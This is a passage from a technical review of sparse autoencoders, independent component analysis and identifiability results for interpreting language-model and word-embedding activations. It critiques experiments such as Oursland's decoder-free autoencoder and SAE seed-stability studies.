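BeFOND's advantage in concept detection is small, and Gemma Scope is slightly ahead at the two smaller widths. The RAVEL results are stronger evidence for BeFOND, because it leads by at least 3.7 percentage points at every width and keeps improving as the dictionary grows.

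At the largest width, BeFOND matched Gemma Scope's concept detection after about 6 million training tokens, compared with Gemma Scope's 8 billion. This ratio of more than 1,000 overstates how much BeFOND's method reduces the data needed. The BatchTopK SAE nearly matched Gemma Scope with 50 million tokens, so reaching this score seems to take far less data than Gemma Scope used. BeFOND and BatchTopK also received whitened activations, and computing the whitening took 500 million tokens. BeFOND uses more computation per token, and training it takes 12 to 14 times as long as training BatchTopK on the same data.

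### Better inference with the same dictionary

If one-layer encoders were the main problem, replacing the encoder of a trained SAE should help. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, using synthetic data with known sources. They kept each SAE's dictionary but computed the codes with FISTA, a standard sparse coding algorithm that alternates gradient steps with a threshold. Each gradient step uses $\Phi^\top(x - \Phi z) = \Phi^\top x - \Phi^\top\Phi z$, so FISTA contains the same kind of inhibition as BeFOND.

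Running FISTA with the SAE's learned dictionary did not close the gap in recovery, whether FISTA started from zero or from the SAE's own code. But with the true dictionary, FISTA recovered the sources almost perfectly, even for combinations of sources that were absent from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck, because many of the SAEs' learned directions were substantially wrong. Explaining away can divide an input correctly among the units only if their directions are right.

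Competition could still help during training, when the inferred codes determine how the dictionary changes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used FISTA to learn a dictionary from the start. With 100 sources, its recovery score reached about 0.98 after 1,000 training examples, while SAEs scored lower even with more data. With 10,000 sources, the score fell to about 0.3. On Gemma-2-2B, classifiers trained on the codes from this method averaged 95.8% accuracy over eight text datasets, compared with 94.6% for a top-k SAE and 95.6% for the raw activations.

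## An autoencoder without a decoder that joins competition to InfoMax

Oursland's decoder-free autoencoder combines the softmax competition of a mixture model with the variance and decorrelation penalties derived from InfoMax. The encoder is a single linear layer with a ReLU, $d = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$, and the loss for one input is

$$L = -\log\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{-d_j} \;-\; \lambda_{\text{var}}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log \mathrm{Var}(d_j) \;+\; \lambda_{\text{tc}}\,\lVert \mathrm{Corr}(d) - I\rVert_F^2$$

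The variances and correlations come from a batch of inputs. The loss has no reconstruction term and no sparsity penalty.

Each unit's value is a distance, so a low value means a good match, the reverse of the convention for SAEs. This interpretation comes from the Gaussian distribution. Along a direction $v$ in which a Gaussian has standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance of $x$ from the mean $\mu$, in standard deviations, is $|v^\top(x - \mu)|/\sigma$. This equals $|w^\top x + b|$ for $w = v/\sigma$ and $b = -w^\top\mu$. The ReLU replaces the absolute value and sets negative values of $w^\top x + b$ to zero, so a unit is at distance zero from every point in a half-space.

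The first term is the log-sum-exp loss, whose gradient with respect to $d_j$ is the responsibility $r_j$. A companion paper, *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (Oursland, 2025), credits this identity to Fisher. The other two terms are meant to replace the log-determinant in the likelihood of a Gaussian mixture.

### What the log-determinant prevents

The log-density of a Gaussian component is

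$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12 (x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu) - \tfrac12\log\det\Sigma + \text{constant}$$

The log-determinant term rewards small covariances, although Oursland writes that it "penalizes components with small covariance" and that a component could shrink to a point without it. In one dimension, the term is $-\tfrac12\ln\sigma^2$, which rises by 2.3 when the variance $\sigma^2$ falls from 1 to 0.01. If the data has variance $v$ around the mean, the average log-density is $-v/(2\sigma^2) - \tfrac12\ln\sigma^2$ plus a constant. This is highest at $\sigma^2 = v$. Without the log-determinant term, the best $\sigma^2$ is infinite, which makes every distance zero.

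Components of a Gaussian mixture can shrink to a point even with the log-determinant in place. Rocci, Gattone and Di Mari (2016), in *A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling*, explain that the likelihood grows without bound if a component becomes infinitely thin in one direction while its mean lines up with a data point in that direction. The remedies they review add constraints or penalties that keep the eigenvalues of the covariance matrices away from zero.

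The term's real function is clearer when the term is written using the weights. If $\Sigma^{-1} = W^\top W$, then $-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma = \log|\det W|$, which falls to minus infinity as the weights shrink to zero. The companion paper, revised in July 2026, derives this version correctly, and Oursland notes there that without the term, training can shrink the weights until every input is at distance zero. A later section still gives the older explanation.

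The two penalties oppose this kind of collapse. For linear units with a square $W$, half the log-determinant of the units' covariance matrix equals $\log|\det W|$ plus a constant. Its second-order approximation gives the variance reward and the squared-correlation penalty, with the penalty weighted half as much as the reward. Oursland gives both a weight of 1.

However, this is the determinant from ICA, which involves all units together. A Gaussian mixture has a separate determinant for each component, inside the sum:

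$$-\log\sum_j \exp\!\big(-\tfrac12\lVert W_j x + b_j\rVert^2 + \log|\det W_j|\big)$$

The gradient of each determinant is then weighted by the component's responsibility. In the decoder-free model, every unit gets the full variance reward, even if its responsibility is near zero. Also, $e^{-d_j}$ equals 1 throughout a half-space, so its integral is infinite and it cannot be normalized into a probability density. The model is better described as a mixture-like loss with ICA-like penalties than as a mixture with "identical" mathematics, as Oursland calls it.

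### Removing one term at a time

Oursland trained the model with 64 units on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Each setting had three runs of 100 passes through the data, with Adam as the optimiser. A unit counts as dead if its variance is below 0.01, and redundancy is $\lVert \mathrm{Corr}(d) - I\rVert_F^2$. The last column gives the average entropy of the responsibilities in nats, which is highest when all units share an input equally:

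| Terms in the loss | Dead units | Redundancy | Responsibility entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp only | 64 of 64 | – | 4.16 |
| Log-sum-exp and variance | 0 | 1,875 | 3.77 |
| All three | 0 | 29 | 3.85 |
| Variance and decorrelation only | 0 | 28 | 1.99 |

In the first row, the units failed by matching every input, which is the opposite of shrinking to points. This fits the corrected derivation. If every unit is at distance zero from every input, the log-sum-exp term reaches its minimum of $-\ln 64$, and the responsibilities are uniform, with an entropy of $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$.

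Adding the variance term kept all units alive but left them redundant. The correlation matrix has 4,032 off-diagonal entries, so a redundancy of 1,875 corresponds to a root-mean-square correlation of 0.68. Oursland calls these units nearly identical, which overstates the overlap. Decorrelation reduced the root-mean-square correlation to 0.085.

The two penalties achieved the same results without the log-sum-exp term. The only reported difference is that adding competition raised the entropy from 1.99 to 3.85, making the assignment of inputs to units less selective.

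Oursland also compared gradients with responsibilities for 8,192 random values and found a maximum difference of about $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$. The two are equal by algebra, so this comparison checks the software and provides no evidence about what the model learns.

### Comparison with a standard SAE

The benchmark used the same data and number of units, with five runs per model. The SAE had an L1 weight of 0.01, which Oursland did not tune. To measure the quality of the codes, Oursland froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the digit:

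| | Decoder-free model | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 93.4% | 90.3% |
| Nonzero units per image | 17.2 of 64 | 32.2 of 64 |
| Parameters | 50,240 | 101,200 |
| Mean squared reconstruction error | 0.143 | 0.026 |

A linear classifier on the raw pixels scores about 92%, so the SAE's code did worse than the pixels themselves, and beating it by three points is weak evidence for the decoder-free model. The reconstruction figures are not directly comparable, because Oursland used $W^\top$ in place of a trained decoder for the decoder-free model. Both codes have far fewer units than the images have pixels, whereas SAEs for language models are usually overcomplete.

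The experiment doesn't show whether competition contributed to the higher accuracy, because Oursland reports no probe accuracy for the version with only the variance and decorrelation terms. That version had equally few dead units and equally little redundancy.

Images of the encoder weights show recognisable digits for the decoder-free model and mostly noise for the SAE. Oursland takes the digits as evidence that the units are prototypes competing for inputs. But the comparison shows only encoders, and an SAE's dictionary is in its decoder. Reading a unit's output as a distance also complicates the prototype interpretation. If a unit has positive weights in the shape of a 3, images of a 3 give it a high value, which means a large distance, so its half-space of matches contains mostly other images.

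Oursland argues that an SAE needs its decoder mainly to prevent dead and duplicate units. On this account, a dead unit worsens reconstruction and so gets a gradient that revives it, while the L1 penalty suppresses duplicates. Neither mechanism is reliable. A ReLU unit that is always off gets no gradient, and the L1 penalty does not rise when two copies share a direction.

### About 47 matches per image

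The analysis from here to the discussion of language models is not in Oursland's paper, but it follows from the published formulas and results.

Oursland presents 17.2 nonzero units out of 64 per image as a sparse code, but zero means a perfect match, so the average image matches the other 46.8 units. If responsibility for an image were split equally among 47 matching units and the rest had none, the entropy would be $\ln 47 \approx 3.85$, which is the reported value. Each matching unit would have a responsibility of about 0.021, compared with 0.016 if all 64 had equal responsibility. Competition therefore excludes about a quarter of the units and barely distinguishes among the others.

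Earlier work on clustering measures how much such an assignment reveals. *Learning Discrete Representations via Information Maximizing Self-Augmented Training* (2017) trains a network to assign each input $x$ to a cluster $y$ by maximising their mutual information, $H(y) - H(y \mid x)$, with an added regularisation term. $H(y)$ is high when the clusters are equally large, and $H(y \mid x)$ is low when each input clearly belongs to one cluster. *A Tutorial on Discriminative Clustering and Mutual Information* (2025) traces this objective to Bridle and colleagues in 1992, who called the two properties fairness and firmness.

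If $y$ is the unit responsible for an image, $H(y)$ is at most $\ln 64$. The assignment in the full model therefore carries at most $4.16 - 3.85 = 0.31$ nats about the image, while identifying one of ten equally common digits takes 2.30 nats. Without the log-sum-exp term, the limit is 2.17 nats. The full model's low limit makes it unlikely that each unit is a prototype for its own group of images. The code itself could still be good, since the classifier uses the 64 distances and not the responsibilities.

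Stronger competition would not necessarily solve this. The tutorial describes an experiment in which each data point could be assigned to any cluster to maximise mutual information. The clusters were balanced but matched none of the three groups in the data. A useful assignment also depends on how the model measures similarity.

### A loss without a minimum

Multiplying all weights and biases by $c > 1$ multiplies every distance by $c$. The correlations stay the same, and with $\lambda_{\text{var}} = 1$ the loss becomes

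$$L(cW, cb) = -\log\sum_j e^{-c\,d_j} - \sum_j\log\mathrm{Var}(d_j) - 2m\ln c + \lVert \mathrm{Corr}(d) - I\rVert_F^2$$

If an input has at least one unit at distance zero (a match), the first term stays between $-\ln 64$ and 0. Scaling up the weights can therefore raise it by at most 4.16, while each doubling of the weights lowers the loss by $128\ln 2 \approx 89$. If every training image has a match, the loss has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it just by enlarging the weights. An image without a match would eventually stop this, because its first term grows in proportion to the scale factor $c$. Such images are probably rare, since the average image has about 47 matches.

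This may explain a result that Oursland found puzzling. Adam reached much lower losses than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes steps proportional to the gradient, but its features were no better:

| Learning rate | SGD: loss / probe accuracy | Adam: loss / probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | −520 / 92.2% | −745 / 92.9% |
| 0.001 | −676 / 92.6% | −999 / 93.5% |
| 0.01 | −795 / 93.6% | −1,215 / 93.5% |
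| 0.1 | −967 / 93.5% | −1,420 / 93.1% |

Larger weights don't change which units are zero or how the units correlate, and a linear classifier can compensate for the scale. Oursland suggests that responsibilities make the loss easy to optimise, so the optimiser and learning rate matter little, but growth in scale alone would produce a similar pattern.

The size of the SGD losses supports this. Let $s$ be the scale of one unit's weights. The variance term contributes $-2\ln s$ to the loss, with a slope of $-2/s$, so gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ increases $s$ by about $2\eta/s$ per step. If $s$ starts small, $s^2 \approx 4\eta t$ after $t$ steps. A tenfold increase in the learning rate then raises each unit's variance tenfold and lowers the total loss by $64\ln 10 \approx 147$. The observed drops are 156, 119 and 172, which average 149.

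Adam's steps shrink much less than the gradient does, so the weights can grow roughly in proportion to the learning rate. That growth would lower the loss by up to 295 for each tenfold increase in the learning rate, and the observed average drop is 225. This explanation remains a hypothesis because Oursland does not report the size of the weights. Recording their size during training, or fixing the length of each weight vector, would test it directly.

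Growing weights also weaken the competition. A unit at distance 1 initially has 37% as much responsibility as a matching unit, but only 0.005% as much once the weights are ten times as large. The matching units have most of the responsibility but learn nothing from it, because a ReLU passes no gradient when its output is zero. If 47 units match an image and the other 17 are at distance 5, only 0.24% of the responsibility belongs to units that can learn from it. In the EM algorithm for a Gaussian mixture, by contrast, an input has the most influence on the units with the most responsibility for it.

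### A mixture model for language-model activations

Oursland tested only images and names language-model activations as an open question. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, trained a related model on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. Theirs is a true mixture, with 1,000 to 32,000 Gaussian components. Component $k$ describes an activation as

$$x = \mu_k + W_k z_k + \varepsilon$$

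where $\mu_k$ is its centre, the columns of $W_k$ are ten directions in which activations vary around that centre, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Gradient descent on the exact log-likelihood fits all components together, using 100 million activations per model. The likelihood includes the log-determinant for each component, so it needs no variance or decorrelation penalties. All components share the same noise variances, which also makes it harder for any one of them to shrink to a point.

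Some components are narrow, such as one for the word "in" in different contexts, while others cover a broad topic such as films or emotions. With more components, Gemma's became mostly narrow, but Llama's remained mostly broad even with 32,000. Neighbouring components often cover one larger concept together, so a single component may cover only part of a concept.

Shafran and colleagues also tested steering, which changes a model's output by editing its activations. Moving an activation towards a component's centre worked better than using SAE features in most settings, typically scoring about twice as high for coherence and for expressing the intended concept. On tests of locating the information a model uses for a task, the mixture outperformed large SAEs, and it beat a strong supervised method on five of eight tasks.

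These results show that units which compete for whole activations can be useful in language models, but not that Oursland's loss would find such units, because its half-spaces have no centres and its competition is much weaker. The mixture also has the same limitation as the decorrelation penalties. Rotating the columns of $W_k$ among themselves leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the data can identify a component's ten-dimensional subspace but not ten separate directions within it.

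## When separation recovers the true sources

Identifiability means that every optimum of an objective recovers the same sources, up to order and scale. This is impossible when a solution can be rotated without changing the objective's value, as in the mixture model. Mathematicians have proved identifiability for some models by assuming that the sources are independent, and for others by assuming that they are sparse.

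### Comon's theorem

Comon proved in 1994 that linear ICA is identifiable. Suppose $x = As$, where $A$ is square and invertible, the sources are independent and not constant, and at most one of them is Gaussian. If an invertible matrix $W$ makes the units $u = Wx$ pairwise independent, then each unit is a different source multiplied by a constant.

The proof again uses the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, which implies that a non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one of several independent units. Let $C = WA$, so that $u = Cs$. Each non-Gaussian source's column of $C$ then has a single nonzero entry. No two of these entries can be in the same row, because the two columns would be proportional and $C$ could not be invertible. If no source is Gaussian, this completes the proof. If one is, the other sources' entries occupy all rows but one, and the remaining row can only have an entry from the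 Gaussian source. The Gaussian source cannot also contribute to a second unit, because the two units would share only that source and would be correlated.

The theorem fails with two Gaussian sources because rotating an independent Gaussian pair of equal variance gives another independent pair. It places no other condition on the shapes of the distributions, so it also covers non-Gaussian sources with zero excess kurtosis.

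An algorithm that assumes the wrong density can still miss the sources, as in the earlier example with $\pm1$ sources. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) analyses how a wrong density affects gradient ascent on the ICA likelihood. For a density proportional to $1/\cosh u$, scale each source so that $E[s_i \tanh s_i] = 1$, and let $\zeta_i = E[s_i^2]\,E[1/\cosh^2 s_i]$. With small enough steps, the correct solution is stable if $\zeta_i\zeta_j > 1$ for every pair of sources. A Gaussian source has $\zeta = 1$, while a $\pm1$ source has $\zeta \approx 0.44$. With two $\pm1$ sources, the product is well below 1, and any small rotation away from the correct solution grows. Extended InfoMax compares the same averages to choose a density for each unit.

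The theorem also has a version for superposition. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), the data determine the directions of any number of independent sources if no source is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line. The second condition excludes the pairs of opposite directions that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks, and it explains why ICA finds only one component in the network that stores $s_1 - s_2$. Knowing the directions is not enough to recover the sources' values, because many codes fit each activation when the dictionary is overcomplete.

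### Nonlinear mixing

The sources behind a text or an image may not combine linearly. Suppose instead that $x = f(s)$, where $f$ is an unknown, smooth and invertible function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence then identifies nothing, by extending a construction that Darmois published in 1952. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews their method, which builds independent outputs from any continuous data:

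1. Let $y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1)$, the share of the data whose first coordinate is at most $x_1$. This output is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Let $y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid y_1)$, the same share among data points with the same $y_1$. For every value of $y_1$, this output is again uniform, so $y_1$ carries no information about it.
3. Continue in the same way, with each new output conditioned on all the earlier ones.

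For example, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, with $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and $x_2 = s_2$. When $s_1 + s_2 \le 1$, the steps give

$$y_1 = \tfrac12 (s_1 + s_2)^2, \qquad y_2 = \frac{s_2}{s_1 + s_2}$$

and a mirror-image formula covers larger sums. Sources of 0.2 and 0.6 give outputs of 0.32 and 0.75. Both outputs depend on both sources, yet they are independent and uniform, exactly like the sources themselves. Starting from $x_2$ instead of $x_1$ gives the true sources. No statistical test of the outputs can tell the two results apart. Linear ICA would succeed on this data only because it never considers nonlinear maps such as the formula for $y_2$.

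There are infinitely many other solutions. If we convert each of the two uniform outputs into a Gaussian, rotate the pair by any angle and convert each one back, we get another independent, uniform pair. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) notes that wrong solutions can have exactly the same distributions as the true sources, so assuming non-Gaussian sources does not help here.

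That review describes a 2019 result by Locatello and colleagues as a slight variation of the same construction. They studied disentanglement, which means learning a separate unit for each factor behind the data, such as an object's position or rotation. An objective that only rewards independent units, such as a penalty on total correlation, cannot guarantee disentanglement. When such an objective succeeds, as in the image experiments of Chen and colleagues, the architecture or training process must have favoured the right solution.

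Extra information can restore identifiability. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) lists results in which the sources are independent given an auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp, an environment index or a class label. A wrong solution then has to keep its outputs independent for every value of this variable, which is much harder. Suppose the data above belong to one class, and a second class has $s_1$ uniform between 0 and 0.5. The true sources are independent in both classes. But in the second class, $y_1 = 0.5$ implies $y_2 \ge 0.5$, while values of $y_1$ below 0.125 allow any $y_2$. The outputs are therefore dependent in the second class, which rules out the wrong solution.

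### Sparsity and the spark condition

Sparsity can make a code unique even when the sources are not statistically independent. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than $2k$, each activation has at most one code with $k$ or fewer active sources. Subtracting two different codes for the same activation would give a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero, which the spark condition rules out.

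Suppose five sources have as their directions the four axes of a four-dimensional space and $(1,1,1,1)$. Any four of these directions are linearly independent but all five are not, so the spark is 5 and an activation has at most one code with two or fewer active sources. The activation $(3,1,1,1)$ is twice the first axis plus the fifth direction, and every other code for it has at least four active sources. If the fifth direction is $(1,1,0,0)$ instead, the spark falls to 3, and the activation $(1,1,0,0)$ could come from the fifth source alone or from the first two together.

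Any $d + 1$ directions in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the condition can cover at most $d/2$ active sources. It is sufficient but not always necessary. In the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart, the spark is 3, but two active sources still have a unique code because the sources cannot be negative.

Without such conditions, even a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves this using directions that lie in the same plane. Suppose a dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and two more directions proportional to $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$. An equal mix of the first two gives the activation $(3, 3)$, and so does an equal mix of the last two. Two SAEs with this dictionary could each reconstruct the activation perfectly using two active units, with no active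 units in common.

### Sources in trained classifiers

In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) study when a classifier's activations contain the true sources. In their model, an unknown invertible function turns a vector $s$ of $n$ sources into an input, which a network turns into a $d$-dimensional activation $h(s)$. A linear readout $U$ then gives the class probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(U h(s))$. The true probabilities are $\mathrm{softmax}(Ms)$, where the rows of $M$ average to zero. The rank $r$ of $M$ is the number of linearly independent combinations of sources that affect the label.

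Their first theorem says that if $d \ge r$, every optimum of the classification loss has the form

$$h(s) = As + \nu(s), \qquad UA = M$$

where the readout ignores $\nu(s)$. At an optimum, the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between two classes $y$ and $y'$ then gives

$$(u_y - u_{y'})^\top h(s) = (m_y - m_{y'})^\top s$$

where $u_y$ and $m_y$ are rows of $U$ and $M$. The right side is linear in the sources, so the part of the activation that affects predictions must be linear too. If $d < r$, the best activation is generally nonlinear, and the network does not recover the sources even up to a linear transformation.

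Individual neurons match individual sources under much stricter assumptions. The numbers $d$, $n$ and $r$ must be equal, and both sources and activations must be non-negative. Within each class, the sources must be independent and exponentially distributed. Training must also find the network with the smallest average squared activation among the optimal networks with a given within-class variance. This last condition favours separate neurons because mixing non-negative sources raises the average square even when the variance stays the same. For example, if two sources have mean 1 within a class, a neuron equal to $s_1$ has variance 1 and an average square of 2, while a neuron equal to $(s_1 + s_2)/\sqrt2$ has the same variance but an average square of 3.

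Superposition requires a different theorem. Suppose the label depends on the sources only through $r$ measurements $A^*s$, with $n > d \ge r$. If at most $k$ sources are active and the spark of $A^*$ exceeds $2k$, then $A$ has the same spark as $A^*$, and the sources are the only $k$-sparse solution for the part of the activation that the readout uses. This justifies sparse decoding once $A$ is known. An SAE must also learn the directions, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will find the right ones.

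In simulations, Zhou and Klindt trained a linear encoder to compress 16 sparse sources into eight dimensions. Given $A$, a sparse decoder recovered the sources almost perfectly with one, two or three active at once, while a linear decoder explained only about half of their variance. When dictionary learning had to find the directions from the activations alone, the average correlation between recovered and true sources was about 0.86 with one active source and fell markedly with two or three. This decline must come from learning the directions, because random directions in eight dimensions have a spark of 9, which makes codes with up to four active sources unique.

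In a separate test with five sources and five neurons, only three of ten runs without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) separated the sources to a correlation of 0.90 within a million steps. All ten did so with the strongest weight decay tested. Moderate correlation between sources within a class did little harm, but flipping the sign of each source with probability 0.1 reduced the score from 0.994 to 0.770.

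The true sources in real networks are unknown, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction, that more interpretable neurons should have closer counterparts in other networks. The prediction held for all twelve ordered pairs of four image networks. The relationship was weaker in GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which they tested on single words. For neurons in the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Even a strong result would not show that the neurons encode true sources, since any simple property of words could produce interpretable neurons in several models.

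The theorems describe the layer directly before the readout, but researchers often train SAEs on the middle layers of language models. A language model's logits are a linear function of its last activation, so their rank is at most $d$, and we can't use them to tell whether the true next-token probabilities have a higher rank. If they do, the first theorem would not apply.

### SAEs trained with different seeds

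If SAEs found the true sources, training one twice should give the same units. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained top-k SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their initial weights. They matched the units of each pair of SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a unit as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For the small language model Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,768 units each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 units shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in each appeared in none of the others.

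Longer training increased the overlap, while adding units or allowing more of them to be active reduced it. Overlap was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among top-k SAEs. Units shared by more SAEs were easier to interpret on average, but many unshared ones also had clear meanings. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its counterpart in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Each SAE therefore lacks interpretable units that another has. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so similarities between its SAEs may come partly from their shared starting point.

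Results may differ between seeds only because training stops at different local optima, which is the explanation Paulo and Belrose favour. The differences therefore do not prove that the loss has several equally good optima.

### Four conditions for agreement

Nelson and colleagues define identifiability without reference to true sources. An SAE is nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and signs of the units. They prove this under four main conditions:

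- The reconstruction error is low.
- The data is dense enough that the values of each set of active units vary in every direction.
- Directions that are active together, or in two different inputs, are sufficiently distinct.
- Units occur in enough different combinations to tell them apart.

The third condition relaxes a standard requirement of sparse coding, which applies to every possible combination of units and is therefore impractical to check. Nelson and colleagues check only combinations that occur in the data. For a set $S$ of directions with length 1, they measure

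$$\mathcal{R}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\,\lVert D_S^\top D_S - I\rVert_F^2$$

where $D_S$ contains the directions in $S$. This is the decorrelation penalty applied to directions instead of unit values, and only to units that could interfere with one another. In practice, $S$ contains the $2k$ units with the largest encoder scores for one input.

They made three changes to a top-k SAE, adding each to the previous ones. The first allows negative unit values, the second adds $\mathcal{R}$ to the loss, and the third replaces the one-pass encoder with five steps. Each SAE had 4,096 units and 768-dimensional inputs. The table gives the average cosine similarity of matched dictionary directions, followed by the share of active units that two SAEs had in common:

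| SAE | Synthetic data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 0.606 / 0.113 | 0.813 / 0.398 | 0.836 / 0.519 |
| With negative values | 0.935 / 0.487 | 0.873 / 0.631 | 0.862 / 0.524 |
| With distinct directions | 0.933 / 0.487 | 0.858 / 0.526 | 0.846 / 0.585 |
| With five-step encoder | 0.999 / 0.997 | 0.797 / 0.375 | 0.807 / 0.356 |

On synthetic data, the complete method was almost perfectly stable. Part of its gain over an ordinary top-k SAE came from the test's design, because the true sources had both signs and an ordinary top-k SAE needs two units for each of them. The same data helps explain why better inference did not fix the SAEs of Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Replacing the encoder with a matching-pursuit algorithm raised the share of common active units from 0.487 to 0.914 when the dictionary was good, but only from 0.113 to 0.172 for the ordinary top-k dictionary.

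On real activations, the complete method had the lowest reconstruction error but was less stable than the ordinary top-k SAE, which Nelson and colleagues suspect is due to an optimisation problem. Greater stability did not make the units more useful for detecting concepts, since all four SAEs for Pythia-160M scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on that test.

The theorem does not cover these SAEs anyway, because their errors are too large. For inputs of length 1, the proof requires an error of at most $1/(24\sqrt{k})$ on every input, or about 0.007 when $k = 40$, even if the directions are perpendicular and the codes are as varied as possible. The SAEs for Pythia-160M had mean squared errors between 0.148 and 0.179, which correspond to an error length of about 0.4.

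Nelson and colleagues corrected the proof after the paper was accepted. While formalising it in the proof-checking language Lean with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, they found that their condition on varied values was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one. Lean now verifies the bounds on dictionaries and codes, but the formal proof starts from a consequence of the new condition that they derive only on paper.

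### Which assumptions researchers can check

Researchers can test part of the linear ICA model directly. If activations were an invertible mixture of independent, non-Gaussian sources, a correct separation would leave no dependence between the units. Oyama and colleagues ran ICA on word embeddings and still found dependence, which is evidence against the model unless FastICA stopped at a poor solution.

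The spark of a large dictionary is impractical to compute, but the largest overlap between two directions gives a lower bound. If no cosine similarity exceeds $\mu$ in absolute value, the spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$. As noted earlier, $\mu$ must be at least about 0.019 for 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions, so this bound can guarantee unique codes for at most 26 active units. Real dictionaries contain pairs with much larger overlaps, so the guarantee covers even fewer active units. The measure $\mathcal{R}$ is more practical, but it describes the learned dictionary on the data tested, and the true directions may overlap more.

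Reconstruction error, agreement between seeds and the variety of combinations can all be measured. The combinations may not be varied enough when concepts form a hierarchy. The proof requires that, for every unit, there are two inputs that share that unit and no other. If "animal" is active whenever "bird" is, any two inputs that activate "bird" also share "animal", so "bird" cannot meet this condition.

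No measurement of activations can establish that true sparse sources exist. Zhou and Klindt call this the largest gap between their theory and real data. Klindt and colleagues argue that the theory also works if the sources are features that a function extracts from the data, but that function is equally unknown. Agreement between SAEs trained from different seeds is easier to test, but it is weaker evidence, because if the loss rewards merging two features that often occur together, every SAE can learn the same merged unit.

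## Experiments with ICA on word embeddings and language-model activations

Nobody knows the true sources behind a language model's activations, so researchers judge ICA components mainly by whether people can name them and whether separately trained models share them. The first such experiments used word embeddings, which are easier to study because each word has only one vector.

### Word embeddings in seven languages

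In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) ran FastICA separately on embeddings for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, using 50,000 words and 300 dimensions for each language. They then paired components across languages by checking whether the components' values were correlated across words and their translations. Many English components had clear counterparts in the other languages, including those for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. Most words scored high on only a few components. For example, *Ferrari* scored high on one for cars and one for Italian things.

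Principal component analysis (PCA), which orders uncorrelated directions by their variance, produced much weaker matches than ICA. Yamagiwa and colleagues whitened both the PCA and ICA codes, so the two differ only by a rotation. ICA's better matches must therefore come from statistics beyond the covariances.

To measure interpretability, they took the five highest-scoring words on each component and added an unrelated word, the intruder. The score is the ratio of the intruder's distance from those words to their distances from one another, so a score of 1 means the intruder doesn't stand out. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.26 for varimax (an older rotation method) and 1.13 for PCA. No people took part in this test, so it shows that the top words have similar embeddings but not that a reader would see a common theme.

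A translation test gave weaker support for universal components. When words were matched across languages by their ICA components, the closest match was the correct translation for 19% of English words, averaged over five languages. PCA components gave 1%, and a linear map trained on translation pairs gave 85%. On a second set of embeddings, ICA reached 43% and the trained map 79%. Yamagiwa and colleagues call ICA comparable to the supervised methods, but it was comparable only to a supervised method restricted to rotations, and only after they distorted each language's embeddings with a random linear map. The distortion did not affect ICA, because whitening undoes it.

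In *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024) extended the comparison to contextual embeddings. They found more than 100 components with shared meanings across GloVe word embeddings and four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M). PCA again showed no such agreement. The ICA components are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one training run, although all five models learned from human-written text and may share its biases.

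### The word intruder test

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, gave a similar test to people. They ran ICA on 512-dimensional word2vec embeddings trained mostly on news and parliamentary text. Each question showed the four most extreme words on one side of a component, plus an intruder from the top 10% of words on another component. Three annotators and two language models tried to find the intruder. The table gives their success rates over all 1,024 sides:

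| Judge | Original coordinates | PCA | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, on average | 31% | – | 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28% | 27% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | – | 51% |

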